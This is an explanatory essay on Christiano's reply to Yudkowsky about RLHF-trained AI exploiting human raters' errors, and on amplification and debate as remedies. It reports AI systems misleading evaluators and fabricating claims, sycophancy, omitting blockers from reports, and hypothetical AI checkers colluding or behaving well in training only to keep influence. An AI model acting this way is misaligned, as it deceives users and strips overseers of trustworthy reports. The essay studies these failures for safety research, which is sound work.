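# Paul Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI systems that exploit human raters' errors

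## What is the argument about rater error that Christiano was answering?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. Developers use it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Human raters make mistakes, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much those mistakes matter once the model being trained becomes more capable than its raters.

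Two posts from June 2022 set out the disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021), replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

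### From ratings to behaviour

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant way of closing the gap between what a language model learns from its training text and what its developers want from it. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and human raters mark which they think are better. Because people can read only a limited number of answers, developers then use those judgments to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to an answer to a given prompt. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually modeled as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities match the raters' choices.

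In the last step, optimization, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. The reward model assigns a score to any text, including text unlike anything a rater saw, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that excessive optimization can yield nonsense that still scores highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, r, so that training maximizes the average of r minus β × KL. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

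Nonsense of this kind is a different problem from the one Yudkowsky raised. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: what the developers want (say, a correct answer), the score that a person with limited time gives, and the score from the reward model, which stands in for that person during training. Gibberish that the reward model scores highly exploits the gap between the reward model and the person, and anyone who reads the output will notice. Rater error is the gap between the person and the truth, a systematic, predictable difference between the score a rater gives and the score the same rater would give with full understanding. The rater can't catch this error by reading the output, because the mistake is in the rater's own judgment.

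### Point 20, premise by premise

Yudkowsky makes the argument in point 20 of the list. He starts from the raters, who make what he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." Regular errors matter because they persist when many ratings are combined, while random ones largely cancel out. There is decent evidence that raters share such tendencies. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed a set of human preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's existing beliefs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked at raters who answer inconsistently. Dropping the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings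 by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, a steadier shift in one direction than pure noise would produce.

If raters reliably give extra credit for a confident tone, a reward model that tracks only the quality of answers will mispredict the ratings of confident wrong answers. A model that tracks quality plus a bonus for confidence will predict the ratings better, so training will favour it. More data of the same kind and a larger model will only make the reward model fit the raters' error more closely. Yudkowsky calls the problem a fact about the environment and not about the optimizer because the ratings contain the errors, so the most accurate model of the ratings includes them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in preference data biases the reward and then shifts the trained model's behaviour.

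Learning the raters' errors does limited harm until something maximizes the ratings, because maximizing selects for answers that are rated too highly. Suppose that a system proposes candidate answers and an evaluator picks the one it rates highest. One candidate in 100 is bad but has some feature that leads the evaluator to rate it above every good one. The evaluator then picks a bad answer whenever the batch contains at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n candidates. That is about 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100, and more than 99.9% for 1,000. The evaluator's judgment is equally good in all three cases, but a larger batch is more likely to include an answer it misjudges. Better raters delay the problem without removing it. If only one candidate in 10,000 is bad in this way, the evaluator still picks a bad answer about 10% of the time from a batch of 1,000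 and almost always from a batch of 100,000.

The illustration assumes that errors are independent from one candidate to the next and that their rate stays fixed, but neither assumption has to hold. If the misleading answers cluster on a few questions, a wider search on the other questions does no harm. The error rate can also rise as training teaches the model which tricks work, or fall if the evaluator improves alongside the model. Christiano's hopes depend on the evaluator improving, with AI systems helping the raters.

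Raters' errors matter much less to this argument when they score an answer too low. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that labelers who cannot follow a very capable model's answer may mark it down even though it is correct. This wastes the model's ability, but a system that maximizes ratings will pass over those answers in favor of ones that raters score too high.

The last premise is that all this is lethal at high capability. Yudkowsky says in point 20 that to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" what human operators reward kills the operators, but he does not say how. He gives part of the explanation in neighbouring points. A powerful AI searches options that people would never think of (point 28), and people cannot tell by inspecting its output whether the consequences will be good (point 29). An overrated plan for some enormous engineering project could do unlimited harm,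 whereas an overrated essay does little. Ratings are probably at their worst for such plans, since no rater has seen anything like them. This premise is the least secure of the four, because it describes the limiting case of perfect learning and perfect maximization, and current training achieves neither. Christiano nonetheless accepted a similar claim, that there is probably no reward function of the usual kind that anyone should want an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible.

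### Why a small error could matter so much

In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a reward that is slightly off in a known direction would be a catastrophe. The other replies that it would be fine if the error were small everywhere.

Suppose an option's rating never differs from its true value by more than C. The top-rated option may be overrated by C and the best option underrated by C, so the top-rated option is at most 2C worse than the best one, however many options the system searches. Point 20 therefore holds only if some ratings are badly wrong, not just mildly biased, and the system is capable enough to find those options. The 1-in-100 example assumes such errors, since its bad answers are rated above every good one. The main question is whether human ratings of real plans also contain such errors, and raters' high average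 accuracy does not settle it.

### Two neighbouring claims

Readers often confuse point 20 with other items on the list, such as point 18. Point 18 is about systems that get high scores by interfering with the source of the reward. A system can deceive or corrupt the people who assign the score, or replace them with something else that produces high scores. Point 20 applies even when nobody interferes with the raters, because their honest judgments already contain errors. The two points can overlap, as when an answer is shaped to fit a blind spot that raters already have.

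The other claim, point 16, is that training a system on a reward may not make it pursue that reward at all. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which selected strictly for inclusive genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly care about other things. In point 20, he argues that the result is fatal even if the system does maximize what it was rewarded for. The two problems need different remedies, since flawless raters would solve only the one in point 20. Someone who thinks that trained systems do not end up maximizing their ratings has a reason to doubt that point 20 describes them, but has not shown that it is false.

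### Has it happened?

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In a reading task, a small model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, such evaluators relied on a couple of simple tests, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest.

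After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the model's outputs, but correctness barely changed. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points in programming, and in reading by 6.0 points with one reward model and 9.4 with another. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. In reading, with the more general of the two reward models, they accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The new wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought to write. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

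There is now good reason to treat these numbers with caution. In their 2026 paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw a version cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from it. They then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model that could handle it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. The pattern did not return even when they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, although accuracy then remained close to chance.

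Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the programming result stands, though it is somewhat weakened because the same kind of truncation affected roughly a third of the programming prompts. The flaw in the reading task is serious for point 20, because Yudkowsky's worry concerns a system that could give a good answer but scores higher with a bad one, and here the model mostly had no way to find the good answer. They do not dispute the general mechanism, which they regard as clear in theory and already seen in commercial systems that learn from user feedback.

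OpenAI described one such case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

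OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no measurements, so nobody outside the company can say how much the clicks contributed. The failure to catch the problem may be more informative. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a trial liked it. That trial relied on the same kind of judgment as the new training signal, and it missed the same mistake.

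*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a newer result, from models rewarded for shifting the beliefs of a "receiver" set up to be either neutral or stubborn. Against the stubborn receiver, the belief shift that one 8-billion-parameter model achieved rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Its fabrication also increased, on one test set from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Nobody was rating answers for quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often human raters err. It does support the step from maximization to exploitation, because training produced false claims that worked even though the reward didn't specifically require them.

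Not every lapse in candour belongs on this list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". A hurried rater might well prefer a report that leaves out the missing file, but that is a guess about the cause, and counting the omissions cannot confirm it.

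## What did Christiano concede, and what did he dispute?

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* contains 19 agreements, 27 disagreements and a footnote listing ten technical difficulties. Christiano labels the disagreements "Mostly stated without argument." He cites only four of Yudkowsky's points by number (11, 13, 35 and 41) and never answers point 20 directly, so readers have to infer his view of rater error from a couple of the agreements, the footnote and several disagreements about related points.

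### What he granted

In agreement 14, Christiano concedes that probably no reward function is safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He limits the claim to physically implemented rewards that could be optimized by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts a model in many small steps to reduce its error.

A reward is physically implemented if an actual process produces it, such as a person clicking a button or a reward model running on a server. One commenter took Christiano's claim to mean that the AI could seize the process that computes the reward and set it to the maximum, which is closer to Yudkowsky's point 18. Christiano's wording covers both this problem and rater error. Like point 20, his claim describes a limiting case, and it does not settle whether a moderately capable system can safely optimize a decent reward to a moderate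 degree.

In agreement 16, Christiano explains why a model would learn people's errors. He thinks a model learns to predict its environment more robustly than it learns a habit such as being nice. Even a model that imitates examples of niceness will eventually learn to imitate the physical process that produced them. Imperfect data makes this more likely because, as in point 20, predicting the labelers' mistakes fits the data better than giving the right answer.

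Christiano makes his plainest concession in the footnote, which he wrote to support a different complaint. Yudkowsky had presented his list as a document that nobody else could have written. Christiano replied that the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) already described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity. ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe.

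Item 4 of the footnote nearly restates point 20. Christiano writes that an AI trained to predict human judgments or to get high scores from people will eventually learn their errors instead of the intended behaviour. The errors in the training data may not matter much themselves, but the AI could go on copying human errors in new situations, with catastrophic results.

In item 5, Christiano goes further than Yudkowsky did by supposing that people make no errors in the training set. On such data, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would give" earn the same score, so the data can't distinguish between them. Christiano expects the AI to end up with the second rule, because an AI that understands the world already has a model of people that it can quickly repurpose. In item 6, he adds that even an AI with no such model may learn one from scratch more easily than it learns to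 translate its own concepts into human ones. If Christiano is right, careful labeling isn't enough to fix rater error, because a model trained on perfect labels could still copy human mistakes on questions that nobody labeled.

In item 7, Christiano discusses the methods his own side favours. Many training strategies can produce an AI that answers questions people would get wrong, but he writes that most of the known ones seem to work only for questions people could answer with a lot more compute (roughly, far more thinking time), and that this "does not always seem good enough." Other items suggest why. An AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could not spot the tampering even after a very long examination (item 2). Gradient descent might also find opaque models of the world much more efficiently than human-style science could, even if that science were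 automated (item 3). The AI would then know things that people could not readily work out by thinking for longer.

### An evaluator that improves

In a parenthetical remark in agreement 14, Christiano also says he is most optimistic about approaches that use reinforcement learning only on a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained." In Yudkowsky's point 20, by contrast, the system becomes more capable while the raters whose judgments it maximizes stay the same. Christiano accepts that this ends badly and proposes never training a system that way.

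The earlier example of an evaluator choosing among candidate answers shows how much difference this makes. The table gives the chance that the evaluator rates at least one bad answer in the batch above every good one. In the last two columns, the evaluator improves each time the number of candidates grows tenfold.

| Candidates | Misjudges 1 in 100 throughout | Error rate falls tenfold each time | Error rate falls a hundredfold each time |
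|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |

The risk shrinks only if the evaluator's errors become rarer faster than the search grows; if the evaluator merely keeps pace, the risk stays level. Christiano doesn't say how fast errors would become rarer or why they would outpace the search, so his parenthetical remark states a condition for success without showing that anyone can meet it. The assumption that errors are independent could also fail badly if the evaluator's AI helpers share its blind spots.

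Two of the disagreements concern whether the condition is realistic. Yudkowsky argues in point 12 that moving from low to high intelligence is a drastic shift, so problems may appear that nobody saw before. In Disagreement 9, Christiano replies that nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI requires such a large shift all at once, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. An evaluator that is updated along the way can keep up with gradual growth, but a sudden jump could leave it far behind before anyone noticed.

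In disagreement 7, Christiano says he expects AI systems to become useful for alignment research, for example by finding problems in proposed ideas, before they become catastrophically dangerous. He concedes to Yudkowsky that this does not remove the problem, since AI systems might fail to solve alignment just as people might. He concludes only that AI would speed up work on alignment as well as capabilities, so fast progress does not by itself favour capabilities over alignment.

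### Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

The two writers also disagree about what an evaluator would need to check. Yudkowsky thinks safety requires a "pivotal act", an AI-enabled action large enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the action would have to be. He also says that no action weak enough to be safe would be enough.

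Points 28 to 30 of Yudkowsky's list explain why he thinks people could not check a plan for such an act. In points 28 and 29, he argues that the AI would consider options unfamiliar to people and that they could not foresee the consequences of its actions. In point 30, he adds that a plan people could not have made themselves must rely on something they did not know, so they could not use their own knowledge to predict everything it would do. He argues that if people could foresee all of the plan's effects, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

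In Disagreement 19, Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident." His only support is an appeal to experience in research and development, where he writes that verification (checking a proposed answer) is much easier than generation (producing one) in virtually every domain. He gives no examples, and a reader soon asked for some in the comments.

The appeal is more convincing for contributions to alignment research, which are Christiano's example of something to verify. Other people can review a research idea, try it on small models and drop it if it fails, but they can't test a plan to burn all GPUs this way. So Disagreement 19 relies heavily on Disagreement 5, in which Christiano rejects the search for a single pivotal act. He thinks aligned AI systems could lower the risk without any one decisive step, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly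 and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth.

One commenter doubted that the last of these would work. People might not trust an aligned AI enough to let it secure their nuclear weapons, or might hold it to laws and borders that an unaligned AI would ignore, so some opportunities would stay open. Christiano himself objects to pivotal acts in Disagreement 6. He argues that a developer with enough hard power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to work than Yudkowsky believes, though he admits that success would be historically unusual.

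Even if Christiano is right that verification is easy in R&D, raters could still make systematic errors. A reviewer might need only ten minutes to check a program that took a day to write, yet miss the same type of bug every time. Point 20 is about how reliably people check work, not how much effort it takes. Item 2 of Christiano's own footnote describes tampering that no amount of human examination would reveal. That is compatible with his claim about easy verification if he means that checking works for early research systems and fails for much smarter ones. In that case, Disagreement 19 implies that there is time for the evaluator to improve, but does not show that unaided people can go on judging AI systems indefinitely.

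### AI systems that criticize each other

In point 35, Yudkowsky argues that another AI can't be relied on to find the flaws people miss in a plan, because sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code and so behave like a single agent. He imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking a nanotechnology design by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. In a simpler version, the designer hides code in the design that the checker can see but people can't. The code is for a new superintelligence that will split the universe between the two AIs.

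Christiano replies in Disagreement 24 that realistic proposals mostly do not rely on AI systems' incentives. Developers can use training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. A checker that kept quiet to honour a bargain with other systems would score worse than one that spoke up, and gradient descent would select against it. In Disagreement 23 he also questions how the systems would reach such a bargain. He thinks early systems will probably be too messy to reason about each other's code except as people do, by watching behaviour and using similar tools. He says he may be misreading point 35, which could be a response to weaker proposals than those he has in mind.

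This argument has merit, but it has two gaps. First, gradient descent acts on what a system does during training, and Christiano accepts in Agreement 15 that, at some level of capability, AI systems with a very wide range of motivations would all perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence. A checker with such motives could object diligently throughout training, then keep quiet when silence served its goals. Second, somebody has to decide which objections are "compelling", and if people decide, their errors shape what the checker learns to say.

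Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of switching between two claims, that AI systems will cooperate with each other and that the activities people can verify and train for will not work as checks and balances. He says the argument fails if either is false. This criticism seems hasty, because the second claim could make the scheme fail even if the systems don't cooperate. A checker that sincerely competes to impress a fallible judge may still raise the wrong objections.

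In disagreement 25, which contains the post's only mention of debate, Christiano takes Yudkowsky to expect that any AI capable of a pivotal act will also be very good at manipulating people. That would make it pointless to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano replies that minds with a human-like mix of abilities would become superhuman at R&D and at persuasion at around the same time, and that either could come first.

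He then gives reasons to think R&D would come first if developers want it to. They would train the system mainly on R&D and give it tools designed for it. Many AI systems would work on research together, whereas manipulation would often involve a single system trying to win a debate. He also expects, "very weakly", that AI has a natural advantage in R&D, because research is so unlike what human minds evolved to do.

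This is the best supported of the disagreements discussed here, though by reasoning rather than data. It assumes that developers can train for good research without also training for persuasion. If human approval determines the score, a model can raise it by improving the research or by making weak research look good. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, approval rose while correctness barely changed, so this kind of training can improve persuasion without improving the work. Objective tests would help in fields that have them. Proposals for aligning future AI systems are harder to test because some important failures may not show up until later.

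### What a flawed proposal proves

In Disagreement 13, Christiano argues that Yudkowsky goes from the fact that a technique does not immediately solve a problem to pessimism about research on that technique. One of his examples is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Yudkowsky points out that training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly teaches it to have unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano replies that a claim such as "interpretability can help" means that some way of using it will work, and future researchers get to choose which, so a flaw in one version does not refute the claim.

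The logic is sound, and it applies to rater error. Point 20 is a strong objection to maximizing the scores of a fixed set of raters, but it doesn't rule out success with some arrangement that uses better evaluators. Still, the argument gives no reason to expect that one will succeed. Christiano acknowledges this in Agreement 19, where he says that researchers chose alignment because it was important and that nobody has made sure it can be solved.

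Yudkowsky could also reply that he never called the problem impossible. He writes at the start of his list that people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that the trouble is having to succeed in time and on the "first critical try". Christiano accepts in Disagreement 1 that alignment has to work on that try. But he disputes that researchers can learn nothing from earlier failures, and mentions toy models of alignment failure that they can already study. The practical question is whether those failures will be similar enough to the dangerous ones.

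In Disagreement 17, Christiano asserts without argument that Yudkowsky does not engage meaningfully with the most serious hopes for solving alignment, and he does not say there what those hopes are. He never names iterated amplification in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, though it is his own proposal, in which a person works with many copies of a model and the next model learns to match the result. A reader who knew only the post would have to guess how the parenthesis in Agreement 14, the remark about AI critics and the reference to the ELK report fit together.

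He also warns readers not to treat the disagreements as his plan. One item concerns verification, and another concerns training AI to imitate human thought, which he gave roughly even odds of being economically competitive when transformative AI arrives. In disagreement 21, he writes that neither of these, nor most of the other items, is part of his central hopes. His research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds. Showing that verification is hard would therefore remove one reason for optimism without undermining his main research bet.

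### The risk in numbers

Christiano did not mean any of this as reassurance. In a June 2022 comment on the post, he put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at about 20%, rather than 99.99%, and thought extinction somewhat less likely. In November 2023, he put the risk of losing control at 10 to 20%.

He published a fuller breakdown between those dates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for systems that people build and 7 for smarter systems that AI builds later. He separately gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within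 the same ten years.

He described these numbers as best guesses that shift from day to day, and said that only the 15% was even related to his job. None of them isolates rater error, so they don't show how much of the risk he attributed to it. He also assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover, and wrote in the comments that without any such effort he would raise the 15% to about 50%.

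## How could AI help keep evaluators ahead, and does it work in experiments?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano says he worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as groundwork for techniques that give raters more help. He expected simple RLHF to run into difficulties and perhaps be unworkable, partly because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical in any form, so they weren't interested in later problems. He hoped to have a first prototype of iterated amplification by about the end of 2018, a schedule he later called roughly 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate.

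Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's frequent objection that such plans are too complicated to work. He says some are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers can build complex things in small steps.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a person and a weak model, model 0. The person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of model 0 and combines the answers. This is slow, so developers train model 1 to give the group's combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of model 1, developers train model 2 to match the result, and the process repeats. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the proposal, expresses the step as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])). H is the person, A[n] is the current model, Amplify gives the person many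 copies of that model, and Distil trains a faster model to imitate the group.

Suppose the person always splits a question into five. Model 1 then condenses the work of five copies of model 0, and model 2 condenses the work of five copies of model 1, or 25 of model 0. After four rounds, one answer stands in for 625 questions at the bottom of the tree, though nobody has to do more than split one question and combine five answers. The person and the copies can also score another system's outputs. This would provide the kind of evaluator Christiano asks for in agreement 14, one that improves along with the AI it judges.

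Mistakes can accumulate too. The full tree contains 781 questions (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625). If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the conclusion, 99.9% accuracy on each answer gives a sound conclusion only about 46% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the conclusion is almost never sound. Amplification therefore needs people who notice bad sub-answers, or ways of splitting questions that still work when a few sub-answers are wrong.

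Yudkowsky's main objection, which he put to Christiano in 2018, was that trustworthy parts do not add up to a trustworthy whole. He used John Searle's thought experiment about a person who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The system as a whole understands Chinese, but the person inside doesn't, so they can't even use it to order food they like. Similarly, thousands of copies working for a day each might together produce a design that none of them understands.

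Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He couldn't see how a series of copies that each start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day would invent the method, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a smarter program. In that case, their good intentions wouldn't affect what the program did. If the program also searched for whatever won the copies' approval, he expected it to manipulate them, and the scheme would then have the same problem with rater error that it was meant to solve.

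Yudkowsky saw a way around this if an AI could imitate a good person exactly, because the imitation would be as safe as that person. He called this the most interesting idea in the proposal. But he thought that only a dangerously powerful AI could imitate anyone exactly, and that a looser imitation might quickly lose the guarantee of safety.

Christiano called these "legitimate difficulties" and agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of them. He too thought perfect imitation implausible, and he was not relying on it. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, not simply from combining parts. He wanted to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. A smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning would look for hidden side effects, and he would use other techniques to search for situations in which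 the model might behave badly. He said that if either task proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be broken into pieces, and he hoped simple experiments would resolve it. Yudkowsky's example doesn't prove that the work of inventing a new method can't be divided. But Christiano's scheme depends on dividing such work, and he offered no worked example of how to do it.

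### Debate

In debate, a second AI helps the evaluator by arguing against the AI being judged. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss. Asked where to go on holiday, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the point most likely to change the judge's mind instead of listing every consideration, and the debate ends when neither has a point left that would change it.

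A debate can reduce a large dispute to one that a judge can check. Suppose Alice overstates how many primes there are below a million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

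Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one AI gives it a proof to check, it can decide those in NP. If two AIs debate optimally over polynomially many turns, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

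In the proof, Alice wins if she has an opening statement and can answer whatever Bob says in each round so that the judge finally accepts. Complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form.

Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy. Their judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake and their debaters have unlimited computing power, so the theorem doesn't account for rater error. For real debates, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true as an empirical question. If human judges reliably misjudge some narrow claims, a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the debate towards those claims.

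### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Christiano himself helped find a more basic problem. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests, many of them on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could say where.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors, though nobody knew how to find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably identifying which one, round after round, would amount to factoring the number. So the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the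 dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, since a judge might learn that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it. They found the physics versions harder to tell from honest arguments, which can also be long and fragile. Checking steps at random helps little, because if one of 1,000 steps is false, checking ten finds it 1% of the time.

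They concluded that the earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic" because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Debaters with limited computing power may still let a judge verify arguments too large for a person to check, but perhaps only arguments that are small compared with the computation spent on training.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change debate so that the AI checking an argument no longer has to locate its flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. An estimator that suspects a hidden mistake can assign low probabilities, and it wins if the prover can't show that any particular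 probability is unreasonable.

They prove that, on average, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. However, an honest prover is sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, a conclusion that needs 100 independent claims is about 37% likely to be true if each claim is 99% likely, but only about 13% likely if each is 98% likely. The protocol rejects unstable arguments like this one even when they are correct.

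An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each claim on its own. The corrected result answers the obfuscation problem for stable arguments, but it doesn't show how many important decisions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many have no argument small or robust enough to check.

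### A better evaluator against a bigger search

Suppose AI help cuts the evaluator's error rate in the earlier example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The evaluator now picks a bad candidate from a batch of 1,000 only about 1% of the time, but it still nearly always picks one from a batch of 1,000,000.

Experiments can test whether AI help keeps judges ahead of the search for answers that fool them, but many measure only whether help makes a judge more accurate on answers that nobody optimized to fool that judge. Those results are useful, but point 20 is about what happens once a model is trained against the judge.

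### Judging answers that nobody trained to win

Early results were encouraging. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, though the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but they also became better critics. Christiano's hopes depend on whether models' ability to criticize improves faster than their answers become harder to criticize.

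Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and debaters selected for persuasiveness helped more. This selection involved some optimization against the judge, because the researchers sampled several arguments and kept those the judge found most convincing, but they did not train the debaters by reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of it probably came from debaters passing on evidence.

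Elasky and colleagues removed that advantage by showing the judge the whole problem, either a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, along with the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that balances correct and incorrect answers. In the other two it made no difference. Nobody trained the models for the task.

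Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is the kind of error that matters most for point 20. The rate of those errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. With only five pairings, though, the explanation for the two failures is only a reasonable hypothesis.

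Human judges are closer to Yudkowsky's original worry, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, too small a change to be meaningful.

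Debate seems to have helped people give up false beliefs, but more than four in ten still ended up wrong on questions with two options. The debaters had no training against these judges and did not know what the judges believed. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

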